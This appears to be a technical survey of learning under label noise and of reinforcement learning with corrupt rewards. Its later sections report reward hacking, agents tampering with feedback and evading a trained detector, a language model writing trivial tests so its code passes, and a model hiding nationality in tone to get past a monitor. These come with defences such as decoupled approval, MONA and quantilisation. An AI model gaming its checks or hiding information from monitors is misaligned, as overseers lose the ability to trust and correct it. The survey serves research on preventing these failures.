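Fast algorithms do less well. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) studies flat boundaries between two classes, where every example lies at least a distance γ from the true boundary. Its algorithm processes one example at a time and adjusts its boundary slightly, giving more weight to examples close to the current boundary. The resulting boundary disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε of the labels, for any small ε. The algorithm needs about 1/(γε)² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, which matches the best known result for constant noise. For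 γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this formula gives 40,000 examples, compared with 80 million for the best earlier method for Massart noise.

If the noise rate were constant, a disagreement rate of η would be the best possible, because the true boundary also disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. Under Massart noise, η is only the maximum noise rate, and the best possible disagreement rate can be far lower. Suppose moderators mislabel 30% of one kind of review, which makes up 1% of the total, and label everything else correctly. The true boundary disagrees with only 0.3% of the labels, but the guarantee allows just over 30%. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, showed that fast statistical query algorithms cannot guarantee less than η in general, even if nearly all the examples are free of noise.

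Without a ceiling on the error rate for each kind of example, some kinds can be mislabeled more often than not. Angluin and Laird give an example. Suppose all reviews are paid and come in two kinds. Moderators mislabel 60% of the first kind, which makes up a tenth of all reviews, and 48% of the second. The right rule, "both kinds are paid", disagrees with 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 49.2% of the labels. The wrong rule, "only the second kind is paid", disagrees with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore picks the wrong one, even though most labels are right.

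Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out how much damage this does. For two classes, they compare how far the labels lean towards the right class with how far the truth does:

signal strength = (q − ½) / (p − ½), or zero if this is negative.

Suppose 90% of some kind of review is paid and moderators label 60% of it "paid". The true share is 0.4 above half and the labeled share is 0.1 above half, so the signal strength is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If moderators label only 45% of it "paid", which is below half, the signal strength is zero. If the strength is above some positive level on all but 10% of reviews, no method can guarantee an error rate less than five percentage points above that of the best possible classifier, however many labels it has. This is because the labels on the remaining 10% may be no more useful than missing ones, and random guesses there would be wrong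 half the time.

The simplest method, training on the labels as if they were all correct, comes close to this limit. Zhu and colleagues proved that it guarantees at most ten percentage points of extra error in the same case, plus random error that shrinks as labels accumulate. Their proof assumes that the learner's candidates include the best rule for predicting the noisy labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) similarly concludes that, in the worst case, the error is at least proportional to the noise level and ignoring the noise works about as well as any other method. Natarajan and colleagues' correction can still help because their learner knows the two noise rates and knows that they are the same for every review, whereas the worst case here covers every way in which the noise could vary.

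Ignoring the noise also worked well in practice. Zhu and colleagues took a network that had learned to describe images without any labels, and used the noisy labels only to train a simple classifier on top of it. This method achieved the best result at the time on CIFAR-N, a collection of small photographs labeled by human workers.

### Malicious noise

In all these models, only the label can be wrong. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study an adversary who can replace the whole example, both the review and its label. They argue that nobody can count on errors following a predictable pattern. A hardware fault, for instance, may be rare but can garble the data in any way when it happens.

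They proved that a learner that wants an error below ε can only tolerate a malicious noise rate below

ε/(1 + ε).

For an error of 10%, that is 1/11, or about 9.1%. The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose everyone agrees about most reviews, and the only ones in dispute are those with photos and those from new accounts. In the first world, the photo reviews are paid and the new-account reviews are honest. In the second, the reverse is true.

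The learner receives examples of paid reviews. In the first world, a tenth of the paid reviews have photos, but one time in eleven the adversary supplies a new-account review instead of a real example. Every eleven examples therefore contain, on average, nine undisputed reviews, one with a photo and one from a new account. In the second world, a tenth of the paid reviews come from new accounts and the adversary supplies photo reviews, so the learner gets the same mixture. The adversary can make the honest examples match in the same way. The learner therefore can't distinguish the two worlds, and a classifier that fits the wrong one misjudges a tenth of the paid reviews.

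A malicious noise rate of β leaves an unavoidable error of β/(1 − β), which is the formula from Huber's contamination model rearranged. At β = 5%, the learner cannot guarantee an error below about 5.3%, whereas with random noise at a constant rate of 40%, it could get its error arbitrarily close to zero.

Kearns and Li showed that, given enough computing time, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples works if the malicious noise rate is below ε/4, where ε is the allowed error. For an allowed error of 10%, that limit is 2.5%. For some types of rules, they also found fast algorithms that tolerate as much malicious noise as any algorithm can.

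A learner that sees examples of only one class can tolerate much less bad data. If paid reviews are those that meet every condition on an unknown list, and there are n possible conditions, a learner that sees only paid reviews has a limit below ε/(n − 1). For an error ε of 10% and 101 possible conditions, the limit is below 0.1%.

Even random errors are hard to deal with when they affect the features instead of the labels. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) considers yes/no features that are sometimes wrong, at unknown rates. Suppose the label depends on only one of two features, A or B, and the true values of A and B agree 90% of the time. If the label follows A, and 10% of the recorded values of A are wrong, then the recorded values of A and B each match the label 90% of the time. The data looks the same if the label follows B and 10% of the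 recorded values of B are wrong. A learner that must commit to one answer therefore cannot guarantee an error below 5%.

As with averages, the learner could return a short list of rules that includes a good one. Cheraghchi and colleagues found a fast way to do this for rules with a few conditions, if the true features are nearly independent. But for many common types of rules, the list has to grow exponentially with the number of features.

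### When nobody knows the noise rates

The correction for class-dependent mistakes requires the rates m and f, which the labels alone don't determine. Suppose moderators label 60% of some kind of review "paid". Perhaps the moderators are always right, and 60% of these reviews are paid. Or perhaps all of them are paid, and the moderators miss 40%. In both cases, the guide should flag these reviews. But perhaps only 45% are paid, and the moderators catch all of those and wrongly accuse 27% of the rest, in which case the guide shouldn't flag them.

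Looking at more kinds of reviews doesn't help, because each kind adds one known number, q, and one unknown, p. With ten kinds there are ten equations and twelve unknowns, since m and f are unknown too. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states that, for any number of classes, the true probabilities are identifiable if the noise rates are known, but if both are unknown, no method can estimate either without a further assumption. Angluin and Laird could estimate the noise rate only because they assumed that some rule was right about every review, so any remaining disagreement had to be noise.

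*Anchor points* supply the two missing equations. These are examples whose true class is certain. Suppose the guide knows that reviews from one agency are always paid and that reviews by its own staff are always honest. If moderators label 90% of the agency's reviews "paid", then m = 0.1. If they label 40% of the staff's reviews "paid", then f = 0.4. For the kind of review with a 60% share of "paid" labels, the guide can now calculate

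p = (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.4) = 40%.

So most of these reviews are honest, although moderators labelled most of them "paid".

Often nobody knows which examples are anchor points, but the learner may still be able to find them. As long as m + f is below 1, q rises with p, so if some kind of review is certain to be paid, it must be the kind that moderators label "paid" most often. According to *Dual T* (2020), a widely used approach is to estimate the noisy probabilities, use them to find the anchor points, and then read off the noise rates.

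The learner has to assume that anchor points exist for both classes, because it can't check this from the labels. If they don't exist, it gets the rates wrong. Suppose that no kind of review is paid more than 70% of the time, with m and f as before. The highest share of "paid" labels for any kind is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 75%. If the learner treats that kind as an anchor point, it will conclude that m is 0.25 instead of 0.1. It will then estimate that 57% of the disputed reviews are paid, when the true share is 40%, and will flag them.

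Researchers have found weaker assumptions that can replace anchor points, but some assumption is always needed. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates the rates from noisy labels alone. It assumes that the rates depend only on the true class, and that each label is more likely for examples of its own class than for those of any other. With two classes, the second condition means that m + f is below 1. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider this whole approach unsuitable for wrong answer keys in language-model training, because a wrong answer can be almost anything, not just one of a few classes.

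### Several raters and no answer key

A guide with several moderators can compare them with each other. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers.

For example, suppose three moderators label the same reviews, half of which are paid. Each moderator is wrong equally often about paid and honest reviews, and the moderators' mistakes are independent of each other. If +1 means "paid" and −1 means "honest", a moderator's correlation with the truth is r = 1 − 2 × (error rate), which is 1 for a perfect moderator and 0 for one who tosses a coin.

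Multiplying a label by the true class gives +1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong, so the average of this product is r. The product of two moderators' labels doesn't change if both are first multiplied by the true class, because (±1)² = 1. Since the mistakes are independent, the correlation between the first two moderators is r₁r₂, and the same goes for the other pairs. The guide can measure these correlations without knowing which reviews are paid. Say they are

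r₁r₂ = 0.48, r₁r₃ = 0.40, r₂r₃ = 0.30.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves r₁², so

r₁ = √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8.

The other two moderators have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the truth, and the three error rates are 10%, 20% and 25%. The guide can use these rates to weigh the votes. Suppose the best moderator labels a review "paid" and the other two disagree. The first vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for "paid", and the others give odds of 4 to 1 and 3 to 1 against it. Multiplying these gives odds of 9 to 12, so the review is slightly more likely to be honest than paid.

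Two moderators would not be enough, because a correlation of 0.48 between them could mean that their correlations with the truth are 0.8 and 0.6, or 0.96 and 0.5.

The calculation has two weak points. The first is that r₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, −0.8. If all three moderators were wrong as often as they now seem to be right, every pair would agree just as often. Swapping "paid" and "honest" throughout fits the labels equally well, so the guide needs a further assumption, for example that most of its moderators do better than chance.

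The second assumption is that the moderators' mistakes are independent. Suppose all three moderators are reacting to how enthusiastic a review is. The calculation will then recover their correlations with enthusiasm, and the guide will mistake these for correlations with the truth. If enthusiasm is the moderators' only clue and has a correlation of only 0.5 with being paid, the best moderator's correlation with the truth is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The guide will estimate that this moderator is wrong 10% of the time, when the real figure is 30%.

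A habit that only two moderators share distorts the result in a different way. Suppose the second and third make some of the same mistakes, which raises the correlation between them from 0.30 to 0.45. The estimates become 0.65 for the first moderator, 0.73 for the second and 0.61 for the third. The second moderator now gets the most trust, although the first is still the best. AI models that act as judges can also share mistakes.

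Several labels per example can also help when noise rates differ between examples. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) proved in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* that three independent labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an example's noise rates, up to swapping the classes. The labels must be informative, which for two classes means that m + f is not 1, and they must all have the same error rates.

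With two classes, counting shows why the number is three. For one kind of review there are three unknowns: p, m and f. If three moderators label each review of that kind, the number of "paid" labels can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The shares of these four outcomes must add up to 100%, which leaves three independent numbers to match the three unknowns. With two labels per review there would be only two. (To measure the shares precisely, the guide still needs many reviews of the same kind.)

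Most datasets have only one label per example. Liu and colleagues discuss getting around this by treating an example and its two nearest neighbours as one example with three labels. This works if all three have the same true class and the same noise rates. In earlier tests that used a network trained on correct labels to find the neighbours, over 99% of examples had the same class as their two nearest neighbours. With a network trained on noisy labels, around 80% did. The same-class assumption is therefore least likely to hold for people who have no correct labels.

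### Raters who may be adversarial

Reward models learn from comparisons instead of class labels, but they can use several raters in much the same way. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust value α and multiplies the difference in reward by α in the Bradley–Terry formula. With α = 1, the formula is unchanged. A rater with α = 0 picks at random, and a rater with α = −1 picks an option whose reward is one point higher 27% of the time instead of 73%. The method learns the rewards and the trust values together.

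A learner can get information from an adversary by assigning it a negative trust value. Once the learner knows which raters reliably prefer the worse option, their answers are as useful as those of raters who reliably prefer the better one. Methods that discard suspicious answers lose this information.

But the learner may get the reward backwards, for the same reason as with the three moderators. Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value doesn't change the probability of any comparison result. Hosseini and colleagues proved that this is the only ambiguity that matters if the largest trust value is fixed at 1 in absolute value, the comparisons link all the options, and the raters' comparisons overlap. The ambiguity is serious because an agent that learns the reversed reward will seek out the worst behaviour.

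In their method, how training starts determines the sign. All rewards start at zero and all raters start with equal trust, so the first updates go in the direction most raters favour. After that, raters who agree with the emerging reward gain trust, and the trust values of those who consistently oppose it turn negative.

In simulations with three reliable raters and one adversary, the method found the right sign in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, it never did. When training started from large random rewards instead of zero, the method found the right sign in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, because the starting point could outweigh the raters' feedback.

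Hosseini and colleagues also tried every possible mixture of reliable, random and adversarial raters in a group of ten. The method was correct about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, did no better than chance when the two were tied, and failed when adversaries outnumbered reliable raters. Random raters had little effect, so three reliable raters could prevail over two adversaries even if the other five answered at random.

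The method also learned good behaviour in simulated robot tasks, in cases where a standard method that trusts everyone equally collapsed. Reliable raters outnumbered adversaries in all these tests. The tests also gave each rater separate pairs to compare, so the proof, which needs overlapping comparisons, does not cover them.

A less consistent adversary is harder to exploit. When the simulated adversary reversed only some of its answers, its trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the method gave its answers little weight. A single trust value per rater also cannot represent someone who is honest on most topics but lies about one. The honest answers would earn that rater a high trust value, which the learner would also apply to the lies.

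## Reinforcement learning when the reward signal is corrupt

A reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions, so it also chooses which rewards it sees, whereas a classifier has no influence over which of its labels are wrong. If one situation gives too much reward by mistake, an agent that maximises reward will tend to find it and stay there. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game in which boats earn points for hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning boat would have.

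### True and observed rewards

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving to each state, which depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Everitt and colleagues extended it to a *corrupt reward* Markov decision process. Every state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which is the target. The agent sees only an observed reward, and a *corruption function* C links the two:

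observed reward in s = C(s, R(s)).

Where the feedback is correct, the corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and outputs the maximum reward, so C(shower, r) = 1 for every true reward r.

The robot can't average this error away, because every visit to the shower produces the same wrong reward. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a milder kind of error, in which the agent sees at each step, at random, either an honest reward or one that an adversary may have chosen. If honest rewards are more likely, an agent that returns to a state often enough will have mostly honest data about it, and can estimate the state's reward much as a statistician estimates an average from contaminated data.

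### Why no policy can do well in every world

Suppose that any true rewards and any corruption function are possible. Take any world and build its mirror image by replacing every true reward r with 1 − r and the corruption function with C′(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is

C′(s, 1 − R(s)) = C(s, R(s)),

which is the same as before. The two worlds are therefore indistinguishable, and a policy behaves the same way in both.

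Let the agent act for t steps, and let G be the total true reward that its policy collects on average in the first world. In the mirror world the same policy collects t − G. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the first world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then t − m, which gives a regret of

M − G in the first world, and

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

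The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret that any policy could have in the first world, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest proves that every policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy, which is the "no free lunch" theorem of Everitt and colleagues. For example, if the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, it may be in the world where the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

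### A few corrupt states are enough

Corruption is usually rare, so Everitt and colleagues next assumed that at most q states are corrupt. They could have limited the size of the errors instead, but in the boat race and the shower the errors are about as large as possible. They also assumed an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and good states are plentiful. At least half of the states that may be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

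An agent that knows its reward may be corrupt can reason about the corruption. It starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule, and maximises its expected *true* reward. It uses the observed reward only as evidence, so it doesn't seek corrupt reward for its own sake.

This agent can still have a regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that may be corrupt. Suppose there are ten such states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting them all, the agent has nothing more to learn and stays in the one it believes is best. Perhaps it distrusts the perfect score and chooses the state that shows 0.9. The observed rewards would be the same in a world where that state is really worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, and good states are still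 plentiful. The agent gets 0.1 per step there instead of 1, so its regret is 0.9, and with 1,000 states it could be 0.999.

The theorem describes a worst case. No policy does better than the agent's when averaged over the agent's own beliefs about which worlds are likely. The theorem is therefore a concern only to the extent that those beliefs may be wrong, but nothing the agent observes will correct them.

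### Decoupled feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it cannot check the reward of a corrupt state. *Decoupled feedback* is feedback about a state that the agent can get without being in that state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it sees a reward of 0 in state 1 and a reward of 1 in state 2. With decoupled feedback, it sees rewards for both states from each state, and both times the rewards are 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. The table lists which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

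| True rewards (state 1, state 2) | Corrupt states, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | none | none |
| 0, 0 | state 2 | both |
| 1, 1 | state 1 | both |
| 1, 0 | both | both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, ordinary feedback leaves three possibilities and decoupled feedback leaves only the first.

Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. This works because at most q observations are wrong, so more than q are right, and the right ones all agree. If at most ten states are corrupt, for example, observing each reward from 21 different states is enough. Under these conditions, the Bayesian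 agent that failed before succeeds, with its regret per step approaching zero.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state has only one observation point, the state itself. Without safe states, the condition requires more than 2q observation points, so it can hold only if q is zero, which means there is no corruption.

The theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. This is plausible for a faulty sensor. But if the person in the kitchen is mistaken about showers, she will be just as mistaken about them in every other room, and 21 answers from her will repeat the same error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor's misjudgements require different assumptions.

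### Asking about one action while taking another

An agent may also be able to tamper with every channel through which people rate it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, looked for a training method that does not encourage this. In their method, a supervisor rates actions with long-term consequences in mind. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and the rating makes only the rated action more or less likely.

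Decoupled approval assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount. Suppose an agent can either work or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating, and it does each half the time. The supervisor rates working 1 and pressing the button 0. In ordinary training, the agent sees a rating of 1 after working and 10 after pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, it presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about. This adds 5 to both average ratings, so working still rates one point higher than pressing the button, at 6 to 5, as it should.

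In the general proof, a *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy by the rating times the direction that makes the rated action more likely. Because the agent draws its two actions independently, the average effect of tampering is the average amount added to the ratings times the average direction. The average direction is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and cannot all rise together, so tampering has no effect on average.

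The proof fails if the tampering depends on which question is asked. Suppose pressing the button changed only the rating of "press the button", and set it to 10. Pressing would then get an average rating of 5, and working would get 1. Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic forms of corruption violate their assumption.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing them.

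| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

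Decoupling cut tampering by two thirds with policy gradients and by more than half with Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each state and prefers the best one. Tampering fell to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The detector caught 98% of episodes when the agent had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment does not show what happens when the supervisor is wrong.

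### Agents that do not plan ahead for reward

Much of the improvement in the apple experiment came before decoupling was added. An agent trained only on the approval of its current action had no incentive to prepare for later tampering, and it tampered only when it came across the blocks by chance. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this short-sightedness into a separate method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

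Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

current reward + expected future rewards.

MONA replaces the second term with a forecast:

current reward + the overseer's approval of the action.

The overseer approves an action if it seems likely to help later, without seeing what the agent does afterward. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

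MONA protects against reward hacking that takes several steps, none of which would be rewarded on its own. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not any later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned points if the code passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its scores rose, but its code did badly on better, hidden tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training, but its code did better on the hidden tests.

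In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality. The ordinarily trained model hid the information in the same way when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, so the monitor did not cause the hiding.

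The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference.

MONA requires approval that does not depend on real outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval. Reward hacking returned because the model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality in its decisions.

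A second condition is that the overseer can judge single steps. MONA does not stop a model from flattering its user in a single answer, or from writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected output. It also rules out good plans that the overseer would not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

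### Choosing at random among good options

When no independent feedback is available, an agent can still limit the damage by optimising less. The Bayesian agent did badly because it always settled in the state it rated highest, which might be corrupt. A *quantilising* agent, proposed by Jessica Taylor, instead picks at random among all the states that look good enough.

Suppose there are N states and at most q of them are corrupt. The agent visits them all, makes a list of those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. If good states are plentiful in the sense above, the list contains at least (1 − δ)N states. (Everitt and colleagues assume this of the true rewards. The calculation needs it only of the observed ones, so the agent can check it.) At most q of the listed states are corrupt, and at worst these are worth nothing. The others are worth at least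 δ, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

A higher threshold δ makes each honest state on the list worth more but shortens the list, which raises the share that may be corrupt. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), for which the expected reward is at least (1 − √(q/N))². No policy can get more than 1 per step, so the regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

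| Corrupt states | Best threshold δ | Regret per step, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The Bayesian agent's regret could be close to 1 under the same assumptions. Randomness helps because the worst case for an agent that favours one state is a world in which that state is corrupt. If corruption were spread randomly across states, choosing at random would not help.

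The agent must choose at random among states rather than actions. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to the same corrupt state, a random action leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time. A quantilising agent with both states on its list picks the corrupt state half the time.

Everitt and colleagues tested Q-learning and quantilising agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. With four goal tiles, quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38.

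The drop with a single goal tile reflects the assumption that good states are plentiful, which is doubtful for hard tasks. Suppose that, out of a million strategies, 1,000 really solve a problem and 10,000 only appear to. A random choice among the 11,000 that look successful finds a real solution one time in eleven. The bound also assumes that the agent can stay in a good state. Everitt and colleagues proved a version for agents that have to keep moving, but it is usually much weaker.

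*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a related method on models that control a robot from images and instructions. In best-of-N selection, the controller generates N candidate actions and picks the one with the highest predicted score. As N grows, the chosen action is more likely to be one whose score was too high. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates makes the robot less dependent on any one score. Without selection, the robot completed the task safely 43.8% of the time. With 75 candidates, the better settings of the method raised that rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Spreading the choice too widely lost most of that gain.

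### When a penalty for moving away is not enough

RLHF limits optimisation with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, usually measured by the *KL divergence*. If the starting model gives an answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), the KL divergence is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over the trained model's answers.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the observed reward as the true reward plus an error. Whether the penalty protects against this error depends on how often the starting model's answers have very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly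 than any decaying exponential function of t.

Suppose a model behaves exactly like the starting model, except that with probability 10/t it gives an answer with an observed reward above t. These rare answers add at least 10 to its average observed reward. The table gives its KL divergence from the starting model for a heavy tail, where the starting model's observed reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and for a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

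| t | Share of answers that change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence approaches zero as t grows, so even a strict penalty hardly affects this model. If the extreme rewards are errors, the model gets a much higher observed reward but is no more useful. With the light tail, the same gain in observed reward always requires a divergence of about 10.

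This result proves that such models exist, but training might not produce them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. One model's rewards for 16,000 ordinary answers roughly followed a bell curve, although its results on random text were ambiguous. When they searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards, the highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of all possible text, and the models were small by later standards.

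Kwa and colleagues proved that the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has no upper limit.

Independence is the doubtful assumption. Earlier experiments with small reward models found that answer quality eventually falls as training continues, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. To see how dependence can do harm, suppose the true reward follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the mean have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no errors. Extremely high observed rewards then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large errors. However strongly the learner selects for observed reward, the expected true reward stays below about 1, although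 much better answers exist.

Developers can avoid the heavy-tail problem by bounding the reward. But this creates a new error when the true values are also heavy-tailed, as a trading program's profits are, because the program would have no incentive to avoid very large losses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. At any fixed distance from the starting model, this limits how far the observed reward can rise, provided large rewards become rare at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive power θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not the 1/t³ tail in the table.

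Quantilisation limits how much more likely any single answer can become, which the KL penalty does not. An agent that picks at random from the top tenth of a model's answers makes no answer more than ten times as likely as before, however high its reward. In the first row of the table, answers with a probability of one in a billion become ten million times as likely, but this adds little to the KL divergence because they still make up only 1% of the total. Choosing from an ever smaller top fraction removes quantilisation's protection. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the selection threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to its level before selection.

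### Rewards that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the observed and true rewards have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions of some base policy, such as a language model before RLHF. This is an assumption about ordinary behaviour, whereas the results on heavy tails concern extreme rewards. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short journeys as long as the cars behave like human drivers. But when the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited indefinitely.

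Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the true gain of any new policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does. With gains measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (observed gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average of P/Q − 1 over the new policy's behaviour, where P and Q are the frequencies of a situation-action pair under the new and base policies. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of P/Q instead, so making something rare ten million times as likely raises χ² far more than it raises the KL divergence.

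The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The observed reward minus r times the true reward then has a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can change the average of a quantity with variance v by at most √(v × χ²). So the observed gain exceeds r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

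The bound applies to quantilisation, which chooses at random from the top fraction x of the base policy's answers and so has χ² = 1/x − 1. If observed rewards follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.9, the bound gives the following guarantees.

| Fraction chosen from | Observed gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 |
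| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −1.86 |

Stricter selection always raises the observed reward, but beyond a certain point it weakens the guarantee, and when only the top 1% is selected, the guarantee no longer rules out a large loss. There would be no such loss if the two rewards followed a joint bell curve, since the true gain at 1% would then be 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.4. But the errors may be concentrated in the top 1%, so a correlation measured on ordinary behaviour is weak evidence of what happens there.

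With a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee for the top half is already negative, at −0.14. A developer who relies on the bound needs a good estimate of r, which requires some trusted data about the true reward. Even a good estimate may not be enough, since Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which a better policy exists but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero.

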